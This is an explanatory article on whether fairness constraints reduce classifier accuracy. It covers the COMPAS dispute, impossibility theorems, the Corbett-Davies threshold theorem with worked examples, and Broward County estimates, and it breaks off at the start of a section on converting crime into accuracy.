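# Do fairness constraints make classifiers less accurate? The cost-of-fairness debate since 2017

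## Fairness criteria and the belief in a trade-off before 2017

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two categories using data about them. Banks use classifiers to mark loan applicants as likely or unlikely to repay, and courts use them to mark defendants as high or low risk. Classifiers often treat groups of people differently, for instance by approving fewer women than men, and computer scientists have worked on ways to prevent this since the late 2000s. Their usual tool is a fairness constraint, a formal condition on the classifier's decisions across groups, such as approving equal shares of men and women. The designer either imposes the constraint during training or adjusts the finished model's decisions until they meet it.

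Many people believe that a fairness constraint must make a classifier less accurate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues gave this belief its best-known form in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They showed that a rule for detaining defendants before trial generally does worse on its own objective when it must satisfy one of several common fairness criteria. But the belief is older, and rests on a short argument that data-mining researchers had used for years. Understanding that argument requires some terms for a classifier's errors. It also helps to know about a 2016 dispute that people often confuse with the argument.

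### Counting a classifier's errors

Most classifiers produce a risk score before a decision. The score estimates the probability that a person has a given outcome, such as rearrest within two years. Whoever runs the model picks a threshold, and the model flags everyone whose score is at or above it.

In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each. The model gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. In Group A, 50 people score 0.8; in Group B, only 20 do. Two years later the outcomes are known, and each person falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table.

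| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, not rearrested (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, rearrested (false negatives) | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in Group A and 32% in Group B. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is 80% in both groups (40 + 40 out of 100 in Group A, and 16 + 64 out of 100 in Group B). Precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is also 80% in both (40 of 50 in Group A, and 16 of 20 in Group B).

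The error rates differ between the groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, which is 40 of 50 in Group A (80%) and 16 of 32 in Group B (50%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which is 20% in Group A and 50% in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, which is 10 of 50 in Group A (20%) and 4 of 68 in Group B (about 6%). A person without the outcome is therefore more than three times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B, even though the model is right equally often about both groups.

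Each of the common fairness criteria picks out some quantity from this table and requires it to be equal across groups.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80% and 20% | 50% and 6% |
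| Calibration | Share with the outcome at each score | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 |

Only calibration holds here. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 each correspond to the same rearrest rate in both groups. At 0.2, for example, 10 of 50 people in Group A are rearrested, and 16 of 80 in Group B.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had decisions like lending in mind, where a positive decision benefits the applicant and equal opportunity protects those who would repay. When a positive decision means jail, false positives have the most to complain about, so predictive equality gets more attention in criminal justice. Hardt and colleagues also objected to statistical parity because a perfect classifier would violate it if the groups had different base rates, even though such a classifier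 always satisfies equalized odds.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-scoring product that Northpointe sold to American courts, was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted anyone scored above "low" as flagged. They then tabulated flags against reoffending for 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been flagged. Among those who did, COMPAS had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

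Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. In a separate response, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that calibration was the right test of bias and found that COMPAS passed it. ProPublica reviewed Northpointe's objections and stood by its findings.

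Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things, and neither had made a counting error that mattered to their dispute. COMPAS looked much like the invented table above, with similar precision and very different error rates. ProPublica did make a mistake in building its dataset, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that correcting it lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

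### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

Two independent studies, done at about the same time, showed that a better product almost certainly could not have satisfied both sides.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied risk scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores in both groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores in both groups for people who do not. The last two apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. Kleinberg and his coauthors proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

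The reason fits in a few lines. Write p for a group's base rate, x for the average score of its members without the outcome and y for the average score of its members with it. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

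Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for decisions made with a threshold. She started from an identity that holds in any confusion table. With FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for precision (statisticians call it positive predictive value),

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the invented table, the formula gives false positive rates of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for Group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6% for Group B, which match the table. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the formula, so their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so even a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates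 would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Moving the threshold does not remove the disparity. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for flagging defendants too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at the higher cutoff they preferred.

These theorems show that fairness criteria conflict with one another, not that fairness conflicts with accuracy. Neither compares the accuracy of a fair model with that of an unfair one. In the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues allow, a model can meet all three of their conditions whether its predictions are useless or perfect. If base rates are equal, it can meet them by giving everyone the same score, which does nothing to distinguish one person from another. The other exception is a model that predicts every outcome correctly.

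Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that a large literature calls the clash between calibration and equal false positive rates the "fairness tradeoff", which is easy to misread as a trade-off between fairness and performance. Long, a philosopher, thinks the clash matters less than people suppose, because equal false positive rates are not a good measure of fairness.

### Why a constraint should cost something

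The argument that fairness costs accuracy needs no theorem about error rates. Let H be the set of all the classifiers a designer could choose, and F the smaller set of those that satisfy the constraint. Let U be whatever the designer wants to maximize: accuracy, profit, crimes prevented. Every member of F is also a member of H, so

the highest U in F ≤ the highest U in H.

The best decision rule that satisfies a fairness constraint cannot outperform the best rule available without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues later built their framework on this point. They wrote that policymakers who adopt a fairness definition are "necessarily restricted in the set of decision rules that they can apply", and worked out what the best rule in each restricted set looks like.

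In the invented table, the model flags 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B. To satisfy statistical parity, the designer can remove 30 flags in Group A, add 30 in Group B, or do some of each. Every such change replaces a decision that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 20% chance, a loss of 0.6 correct decisions on average. Thirty changes lose an expected 18 correct decisions, so the model gets 142 of the 200 people right instead of 160, and accuracy drops from 80% to 71%. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy less. The best way to reach it is to remove the flag from about 19 high scorers in Group A, which leaves accuracy at roughly 74%.

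Because the inequality is "≤" rather than "<", the constraint can leave accuracy unchanged. This would happen if the two groups had the same mix of scores, since the best classifier in H would then flag equal shares of both groups and already be in F. The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can only be determined with data or stronger assumptions.

### Estimates of the price before 2017

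The first researchers to try to measure the trade-off worked in a field they called discrimination-aware data mining. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) modified a simple probabilistic classifier so that its decisions would be independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex. This independence is called statistical parity, and nearly everyone in the field used it as their fairness criterion at the time.

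Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, treated the cost as obvious. "Clearly there will be a trade-off", they wrote, between how accurate a classifier is and how much it discriminates. By discrimination they meant the gap between the groups' shares of positive decisions, and they derived a formula for the price of closing it. If all one has is a classifier's yes-or-no outputs, and one switches some of them at random within each group, the smallest expected loss is

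loss of accuracy = (2 × accuracy − 1) × (smaller group's share of the data) × (reduction in the gap).

For the invented table that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 percentage points, or 9 points, exactly the fall from 80% to 71%. The loss is proportional to the reduction, and Kamiran and Calders admitted that this "could be interpreted as bad news". There was better news for models that output a finely graded score. A designer can then switch the borderline cases first, where the model was close to guessing anyway, so small reductions in the gap cost very little and the price per point rises only later. (The invented model has just two scores and hence no borderline cases, which makes its constraint look expensive.)

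Their experiments were mostly consistent with this. One used census records of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. A standard decision tree was 86.05% accurate, and it predicted high income for a larger share of men than women, with a gap of 16.48 percentage points. Deleting sex from the data did not narrow the gap (it became 16.65 points), because other attributes still indicated a person's sex. They also resampled the training data, duplicating or dropping borderline cases until high income was equally common among men and women. Training on the resampled data reduced the gap to 3.32 points and accuracy to 84.3%.

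A model that predicted low income for everyone would score about 76% on these data. The 1.75-point loss from the constraint therefore removed roughly a sixth of the decision tree's improvement over that baseline, though the loss may still be trivial.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, started from American employment law. Under a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection process looks suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. They "repaired" the input data by replacing each person's value on an attribute with a common value for that person's rank within the group, so that a woman at the 90th percentile of women and a man at the 90th percentile of men got the same value. They could also repair the data partially, giving up some fairness to preserve performance. They measured performance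 as the average of the classifier's accuracy on each of the two outcomes, so coin-flipping would score 50%. On the same census data, a full repair by sex lowered the score from about 74% to 72%. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, with age as the sensitive attribute, the score fell from about 72% to 50%, which meant the repaired data were worthless for prediction. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the datasets, not their method, explained the difference, because other researchers' methods showed the same decline.

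The size of the loss also depends heavily on the fairness criterion. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. They computed what share of the maximum profit the lender could keep under different rules.

| Rule for setting credit-score thresholds | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
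| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender less than a quarter of what statistical parity does. Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for others, and a lender that has to equalize both error rates cannot use that extra precision. It ends up classifying everyone as badly as the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data.

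### Two conditions in the small print

By 2016, researchers had an argument that fairness constraints must make classifiers less accurate, and several experiments in which they did. The argument is valid, but it depends on two conditions that people rarely stated.

One is that U means the same thing on both sides of the inequality. The designer has to judge both the constrained and the unconstrained model on the data distribution they were fitted to. Kamiran and Calders assumed this in their analysis by measuring every classifier against a single dataset, and in their experiments they tested on the original, unmodified labels. This is a little odd given their leading example, an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior posts, because a model that agrees perfectly with those records has learned to favour white men. They saw the difficulty and wrote that with biased labels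 "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable", but they kept the measure because any alternative meant guessing which labels were wrong. Calders and Verwer had tried something similar, with a model containing a hidden variable for the label that an unbiased process would have produced. Feldman and colleagues wrote that lower accuracy might even be "the desired result" where the accuracy came from past discrimination. None of them used the point to argue against the trade-off itself, an argument that appeared in 2019.

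The other condition is that the designer finds the best classifier in H. The inequality compares two maxima, so it need not hold between two models trained with limited data and an imperfect search. A constrained model can beat a mediocre unconstrained one. Kamiran and Calders mention the condition only in a parenthesis, when they call their optimal solutions unbeatable "if our learning methods would be perfect". Feldman and colleagues found a case where learning had been far from perfect. Their plain logistic regression, with no repair of the data, was much fairer and much more accurate than the plain logistic regression that an earlier team had used as its baseline. They thought a single setting, which made the two outcomes count equally in training, might explain the difference.

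## The 2017 theorem on risk thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best rules, with and without fairness constraints, for deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. They assumed that a court knows each defendant's true risk of committing a violent crime and wants to prevent such crimes without detaining too many people. They proved that the best unconstrained rule applies one risk threshold to everyone, while the best rule under each of several common fairness criteria sets a separate threshold for each group.

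### Immediate utility

Write X for everything the court can observe about a defendant. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise, and the court does not know it at the time of the decision. A decision rule d gives each defendant a probability of detention, d(X), which is usually just 0 or 1. The immediate utility of the rule is

u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)],

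where E stands for the average over all defendants. The first term is the share of defendants whom the court detains and who would otherwise have committed a violent crime. The second is the share it detains, multiplied by c, the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. If c is 1/2, preventing one crime is worth two detentions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues called this utility "immediate" because it leaves out the long-term effects of a detention policy.

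Now let p be the defendant's true risk, the probability that Y = 1 given X. Among people with the same X, the average of Y is p, so

u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)].

Each detention adds p − c to the total. With c = 1/2, detaining someone with a 70% risk adds 0.2 and detaining someone with a 30% risk subtracts 0.2. The court therefore maximizes the total by detaining everyone with p ≥ c and releasing everyone else. Group membership affects the decision only insofar as it helps to predict risk.

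Classification accuracy is a special case, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) point out in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* If we treat each detention as a prediction that Y = 1, the share of correct predictions is

accuracy = 2u(d, 1/2) + 1 − E[Y].

The base rate E[Y] does not depend on the decision rule, so the rule with the highest utility at c = 1/2 also has the highest accuracy. This is why a theorem about crime and jail is relevant to classifiers in general. Other values of c weight the two kinds of error unequally. Missing an offender lowers utility by 1 − c and a needless detention lowers it by c, so at c = 0.2 a miss is four times as bad.

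### What the theorem states

Theorem 3.2 of the paper covers statistical parity, predictive equality and conditional statistical parity. Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates only among defendants who are alike in the factors the policymaker considers "legitimate", such as their number of prior convictions.

| Constraint | Best rule |
|---|---|
| None | Detain if p ≥ c |
| Statistical parity | Detain if p is at or above a threshold for the defendant's group |
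| Predictive equality | The same form, with different threshold values |
| Conditional statistical parity | Detain if p is at or above a threshold for the defendant's combination of group and legitimate factors |

The theorem requires that risks have a positive density on the whole range from 0 to 1, so no sizable group shares exactly the same risk, and every interval in the range contains some people. Each best rule is then unique, except for differences that affect people with probability zero.

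The proof for statistical parity is short. Suppose the court must detain the same share of every group. For any given share, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, which means setting a threshold for each group. As the share grows, each additional detainee is less risky than the one before, while the cost per detainee stays at c, so exactly one share is best. At that share, detaining slightly more people would neither help nor hurt. Those additional people would come from just below each group's threshold, in proportion to the groups' sizes, so the average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, must equal c. With two groups, if one threshold goes up, the other must come down. The same argument, applied separately at each level of the legitimate factors, proves the result for conditional statistical parity.

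Researchers had used group-specific thresholds before 2017, and Hardt and colleagues had hinted, without proof, that theirs were optimal. Not all the earlier methods were optimal. The repair procedure of Feldman and colleagues gives the best rule under statistical parity only if one repairs the risk scores rather than the separate attributes that go into them.

### The proof for predictive equality

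The proof for predictive equality is harder because a court could equalize false positive rates with many different rules, including ones that jail some low-risk people and free some high-risk people in the same group. The proof shows how to improve any such rule. A defendant is called harmless if he or she would not commit a violent crime when released.

1. Every detainee is either harmless or not, so the utility formula becomes u = (1 − c)E[d(X)] − E[(1 − Y)d(X)]. The last term is the share of all defendants who are harmless and in jail. If two rules have the same false positive rate in each group, they have the same last term, and the rule that detains more people is better.
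2. Take a rule that satisfies predictive equality but does not follow a threshold within some group. Find the threshold that would detain the same share of that group. Compared with this threshold, the rule frees some people above it and jails an equal number below it.
3. Release some of the people jailed below the threshold and detain equally many of those freed above it. High-risk people are less often harmless, so the group's false positive rate falls.
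4. Now undo part of the release, keeping more of the low-risk people in jail, until the false positive rate is back where it started. The constraint holds again, and the court detains more people than before. By step 1, utility has gone up.

Suppose the court releases 100 people with a 20% risk, of whom 80 are harmless, and detains 100 people with a 60% risk, of whom 40 are harmless. The court then jails 40 fewer harmless people. To restore the old false positive rate, it releases only 50 of the low-risk people, 40 of whom are harmless. It now holds 50 more people than at the start and prevents 50 more crimes, because it detains 60 would-be offenders and releases 10. At c = 1/2, the net gain is equivalent to preventing 25 crimes.

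This swap improves any non-threshold rule, so the best rule must have a threshold in each group. The swap doesn't change false positive rates, so the argument also works if the law only requires these rates to differ by no more than a set amount.

The theorem does not cover equal opportunity, but its argument can be reversed to do so, by fixing the number of detained offenders and looking for a way to detain that many offenders with fewer total detentions. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues later proved that the best classifier under equal opportunity uses a group-specific threshold.

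The result extends well beyond these criteria. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible decision rule and a broad family of fairness measures, with fairness required fully, partly or not at all. They found that the best available combinations of utility and fairness always come from group-specific thresholds. But sometimes the threshold is an upper limit, so the rule selects the lower-risk people in a group and rejects the higher-risk ones. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) had already found this for a constraint that requires equal precision. Precision is the average risk of the people selected, and a lower limit on risk cannot push it below the group's base rate. If another group's precision is below that rate, the only way to match it is to select lower-risk people instead. For statistical parity, predictive equality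 and equal opportunity, the thresholds are lower limits.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups are the same size. In Group 1, risk p has density 2p, so most members have high risks. In Group 2, it has density 2(1 − p), so most members have low risks. The base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. Let c = 1/2, so that maximizing utility is the same as maximizing accuracy.

The share of Group 1 above a threshold t is 1 − t², and the share of Group 2 is (1 − t)². A single threshold of 0.5 thus selects 75% of Group 1 and 25% of Group 2. To get the accuracy in Group 1, add up p for everyone above the threshold and 1 − p for everyone below it:

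accuracy in Group 1 = 2/3 + t² − (4/3)t³,

which at t = 0.5 is 0.667 + 0.250 − 0.167 = 75%. Group 2 is the mirror image of Group 1, so its accuracy is also 75%.

Under statistical parity the two thresholds must average to c, so t₂ = 1 − t₁. Equal selection rates require 1 − t₁² = (1 − t₂)². Substituting for t₂ turns the right side into t₁², so t₁² = 1/2. The thresholds are therefore about 0.707 and 0.293, and the selection rate is 50% in both groups. Accuracy is 0.667 + 0.500 − 0.471, or about 69.5%.

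Theorem 3.2 gives the form of the rule but not the threshold values. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave an explicit formula for the thresholds under statistical parity. They are 1/2 plus or minus t/(2 × the group's share of the population), where t is the number that makes the selection rates equal. Here each group's share is 1/2 and t is 0.207, which gives the same two thresholds. Under this formula, a smaller group's threshold moves further from 1/2, since moving it affects fewer people.

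Equal opportunity needs two equations. The true positive rates are 1 − t₁³ in Group 1 and 1 − 3t₂² + 2t₂³ in Group 2, and they must be equal. In addition, no small shift of both thresholds that keeps the rates equal may raise utility, which works out to

1/t₁ + 1/(2t₂) = 3.

The solution is t₁ ≈ 0.648 and t₂ ≈ 0.343. As a check, 1/0.648 + 1/0.686 is 3.00, and both true positive rates are about 72.8%. The closed-form threshold shifts in *FairRR* (2024) give the same thresholds. Accuracy is about 72.4% in Group 1 and 72.0% in Group 2, for an average of 72.2%.

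| Rule | Thresholds (Groups 1, 2) | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.500, 0.500 | 75%, 25% | 88%, 50% | 50%, 13% | 75.0% |
| Statistical parity | 0.707, 0.293 | 50%, 50% | 65%, 79% | 21%, 35% | 69.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.648, 0.343 | 58%, 43% | 73%, 73% | 28%, 28% | 72.2% |
| Predictive equality | 0.657, 0.352 | 57%, 42% | 72%, 72% | 27%, 27% | 72.2% |

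The symmetry of the two densities explains why predictive equality causes exactly the same loss as equal opportunity here, and why meeting either constraint nearly meets the other. Statistical parity overcorrects, reversing the gap in false positive rates so that harmless members of Group 2 fare worse than harmless members of Group 1.

Selecting nobody would be right half the time in this population. The unconstrained rule improves on that by 25 percentage points. Statistical parity loses 5.5 of those points, or 22% of the gain, and equal opportunity loses 11% of the gain. Immediate utility falls by the same proportions. Different densities would give different losses, and later theoretical work, including Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), has studied what determines their size.

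In the same example, statistical parity means that someone in Group 1 with a 60% risk goes free while someone in Group 2 with a 40% risk goes to jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues saw a tension here between two ideas of fairness, because the unconstrained rule holds everyone to the same standard. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) calls that standard "single-threshold fairness".

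### Fixing the detention rate instead of the cost

A court may find it easier to say how many people it can hold than to choose a value for the cost c. Proposition 3.3 in Corbett-Davies and colleagues lets it specify a detention rate instead. For each of the theorem's constraints, and for no constraint at all, every cost c corresponds to exactly one detention rate f(c). The rule with the highest utility at cost c also prevents the most violent crime among rules that satisfy the constraint and detain a share f(c) of defendants.

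To see why, let f(c) be the share that the best rule at cost c detains. Any other rule that detains the same share has the same cost term, c E[d(X)], so the two can differ in utility only through the crimes they prevent. The rate f(c) falls steadily from 1 when detention costs nothing to 0 when it costs as much as a crime, so each rate corresponds to exactly one cost.

The detention rate that corresponds to a given cost depends on the constraint, though. In the worked example, a cost of 1/2 leads to a detention rate of 50% under the single threshold and under statistical parity, but 49.4% under predictive equality. Comparing rules at the same cost therefore differs slightly from comparing them at the same detention rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fixed the detention rate for their Broward County estimates.

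### Equal average risk and unequal outcomes

A constraint does not reduce utility if a single threshold at c already satisfies it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, expanded in 2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that for almost every combination of group risk distributions with densities, no utility-maximizing rule satisfies statistical parity or predictive equality. "Almost every" means, roughly, that distributions picked at random would have no chance of being an exception. The theorem does not rule out cases where a utility-maximizing rule nearly satisfies the constraint, so that enforcing it would reduce utility only slightly.

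It is tempting to think that the problem comes down to base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had made an exception for equal base rates in their own impossibility result. But a single threshold usually violates the parity criteria even when the groups have equal average risk, as in this invented case with a threshold of 0.3:

| | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' risks | 20% at 0.6, 80% at 0.1 | 40% at 0.35, 60% at 0.1 |
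| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share detained | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 32.5% |
| Precision | 60% | 35% |

The court applies the same standard to everyone and the two groups are equally dangerous on average, but harmless members of Group 4 are more than three times as likely to be jailed as harmless members of Group 3. The groups differ only in how their risk is distributed. Group 3 has a few members who are clearly dangerous, while Group 4 has many who are just over the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the same point with two simulated populations that had equal means but differently shaped tails.

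Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold describes the person at the margin, whom the court only just detains. Detention rates, false positive rates and precision are averages over everyone beyond the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. The problem first came up in tests for human prejudice. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagined police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. Under a common test, the lower success rate would count as a sign that police search black drivers on weaker evidence, though they apply the same 10% threshold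 to everyone.

The averages can even suggest bias against the wrong group. In another of their constructed cases, police search "blue" drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is at least 25%, but "red" drivers only if the risk is at least 30%. Yet they search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers.

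The same happens with real risk distributions. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and their coauthors estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a useful test, while a White patient with a 1.2% risk would get one that was not worthwhile. The researchers later made examples like this central to their case against parity criteria.

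### What the theorem takes for granted

The requirement that no single risk value be shared by many people is mostly a convenience. Zeng and colleagues show that when many people do share the same risk, the best rule may have to choose among them at random. The extreme case is a model that gives everyone one of two scores. To release 19 of 50 people with identical scores, a court would have to hold a lottery.

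Other assumptions matter more in practice. One is that the court can tell from X which group a defendant belongs to. The law often forbids using race or sex in a decision, so some designers give the model this information during training but withhold it afterwards. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a model is less accurate than a rule with group-specific thresholds that selects the same share of each group, unless the two make exactly the same decisions. In their simulated hiring data, past employers cared only about work experience, and women had less of it on average. A model that had to equalize hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex used hair length as a substitute. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have hired and accepted some long-haired men. Withholding the group attribute changes little if the other attributes reveal it more fully. Wilms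 and Heitz trained a constrained model without the group attribute, and it still arrived at group-specific thresholds.

The theorem also assigns the same cost to every detention and the same benefit to every crime prevented. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledged that jailing a defendant who is the sole caretaker of her children probably costs more than jailing someone without children. They wrote that relaxing these assumptions would not change the formal results much. It could change the interpretation, however. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, mention that detaining black defendants may do more social harm than detaining white defendants. If so, the utility-maximizing rule has a higher threshold for black defendants, and moving from one threshold to two could increase utility instead of reducing it. Some decisions do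 not fit the framework at all. A university may want a varied class, so the value of admitting one student depends on who else gets in, and utility is no longer a sum over individuals.

Finally, the outcome Y has to be the one that matters, and it has to be recorded correctly. Courts observe arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, black defendants may be arrested more often than white defendants who do the same things, and the model will underestimate the risk that white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues were less worried about this for violent crime, because the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. The proof still holds if the labels are biased, but p is then the probability of a recorded offence, and the theorem describes the best way to prevent recorded offences.

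### Redlining with calibrated scores

The theorem also takes p to be the true risk given everything the court could know about a defendant. A real court has only an estimated score, and a single threshold on a bad score can be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave an example of this in which the score still passes the usual calibration test.

In a hypothetical county, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. An official wants to release all white defendants while appearing neutral, so he detains anyone with a risk score of 30% or more. He uses prior arrests and other information to sort black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of reoffending, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, since black and white defendants with a score of 20% reoffend equally often, and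 the threshold is the same for everyone. But the official detains every black defendant in the 40% group and releases every white defendant, however dangerous.

The name comes from redlining, in which American lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood so they could refuse loans to well-qualified members of minorities. The imaginary official also discards information about individuals, but to protect them rather than exclude them. Discarding information can help or hurt a group, depending on which side of the threshold the group's average falls.

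Anyone with access to the true scores could do this more subtly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues added random noise to one group's risk estimates, then fitted a new model to them. The new scores were still calibrated, but they bunched around the group's average, and nobody was left above the threshold. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the designer blurred the scores on purpose or had poor data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommended examining the algorithm itself as well as its decisions. They knew of no organization that had deliberately discarded information like this, but warned that carelessness could have the same effect. Calibration is also a weak check because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, a score equal to one minus the true risk would pass it even though it ranks everyone backwards.

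The official's rule is also bad at preventing crime, because it frees white defendants whose true risk is above 30%. If he used the information he ignores, he would both stop discriminating and raise immediate utility. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares rules that all have access to the same X.

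## The 2017 estimates from Broward County

The theorem implies that a parity constraint will generally leave a court worse off, but not by how much. To estimate this, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a risk model from ProPublica's Broward County records and calculated how much violent crime different threshold rules would have allowed. They found that released defendants would commit about 9% more violent crime under statistical parity, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy of roughly one percentage point.

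### The experiment

The sample consisted of 3,377 black and white defendants who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of their arrest. Each had either spent two years out of custody without an arrest for a violent crime or been arrested for one within two years. Corbett-Davies and colleagues set the outcome Y to 1 for those arrested for a violent crime and 0 for the rest.

The records gave each defendant's race, age, sex, number of prior convictions and COMPAS score for violence, a whole number from 1 to 10. These scores are coarse, and Northpointe had not fitted them to Broward County, so the researchers trained their own model on everything in the records except race. They used logistic regression with a penalty that discourages reliance on weak predictors, then rescaled its outputs to make them better probability estimates. They judged the model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly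 chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The new model's AUC was 0.75 on defendants it had not seen, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and did not improve when race was added.

Next they fixed the detention rate at 30%, the share of defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each fairness constraint, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while satisfying the constraint and detaining 30% of defendants. For conditional statistical parity, they counted only prior convictions as a "legitimate" factor and grouped them into four bins (none, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more), which gave eight thresholds across two races. They pointed out that the choice of legitimate factors matters a lot, because the constraint would have no effect if every variable counted as legitimate.

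They ran the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. Each time, they fitted the model and the thresholds to a random 70% of the defendants and tested them on the other 30%.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

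"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. The jail has a fixed number of places, so for each low-risk defendant it holds, a higher-risk one is released.

The single threshold also has a drawback, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss in a section titled "The cost of public safety". Under that rule, the court detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers attributed the gap to more black defendants having high risk scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

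### Converting crime into accuracy

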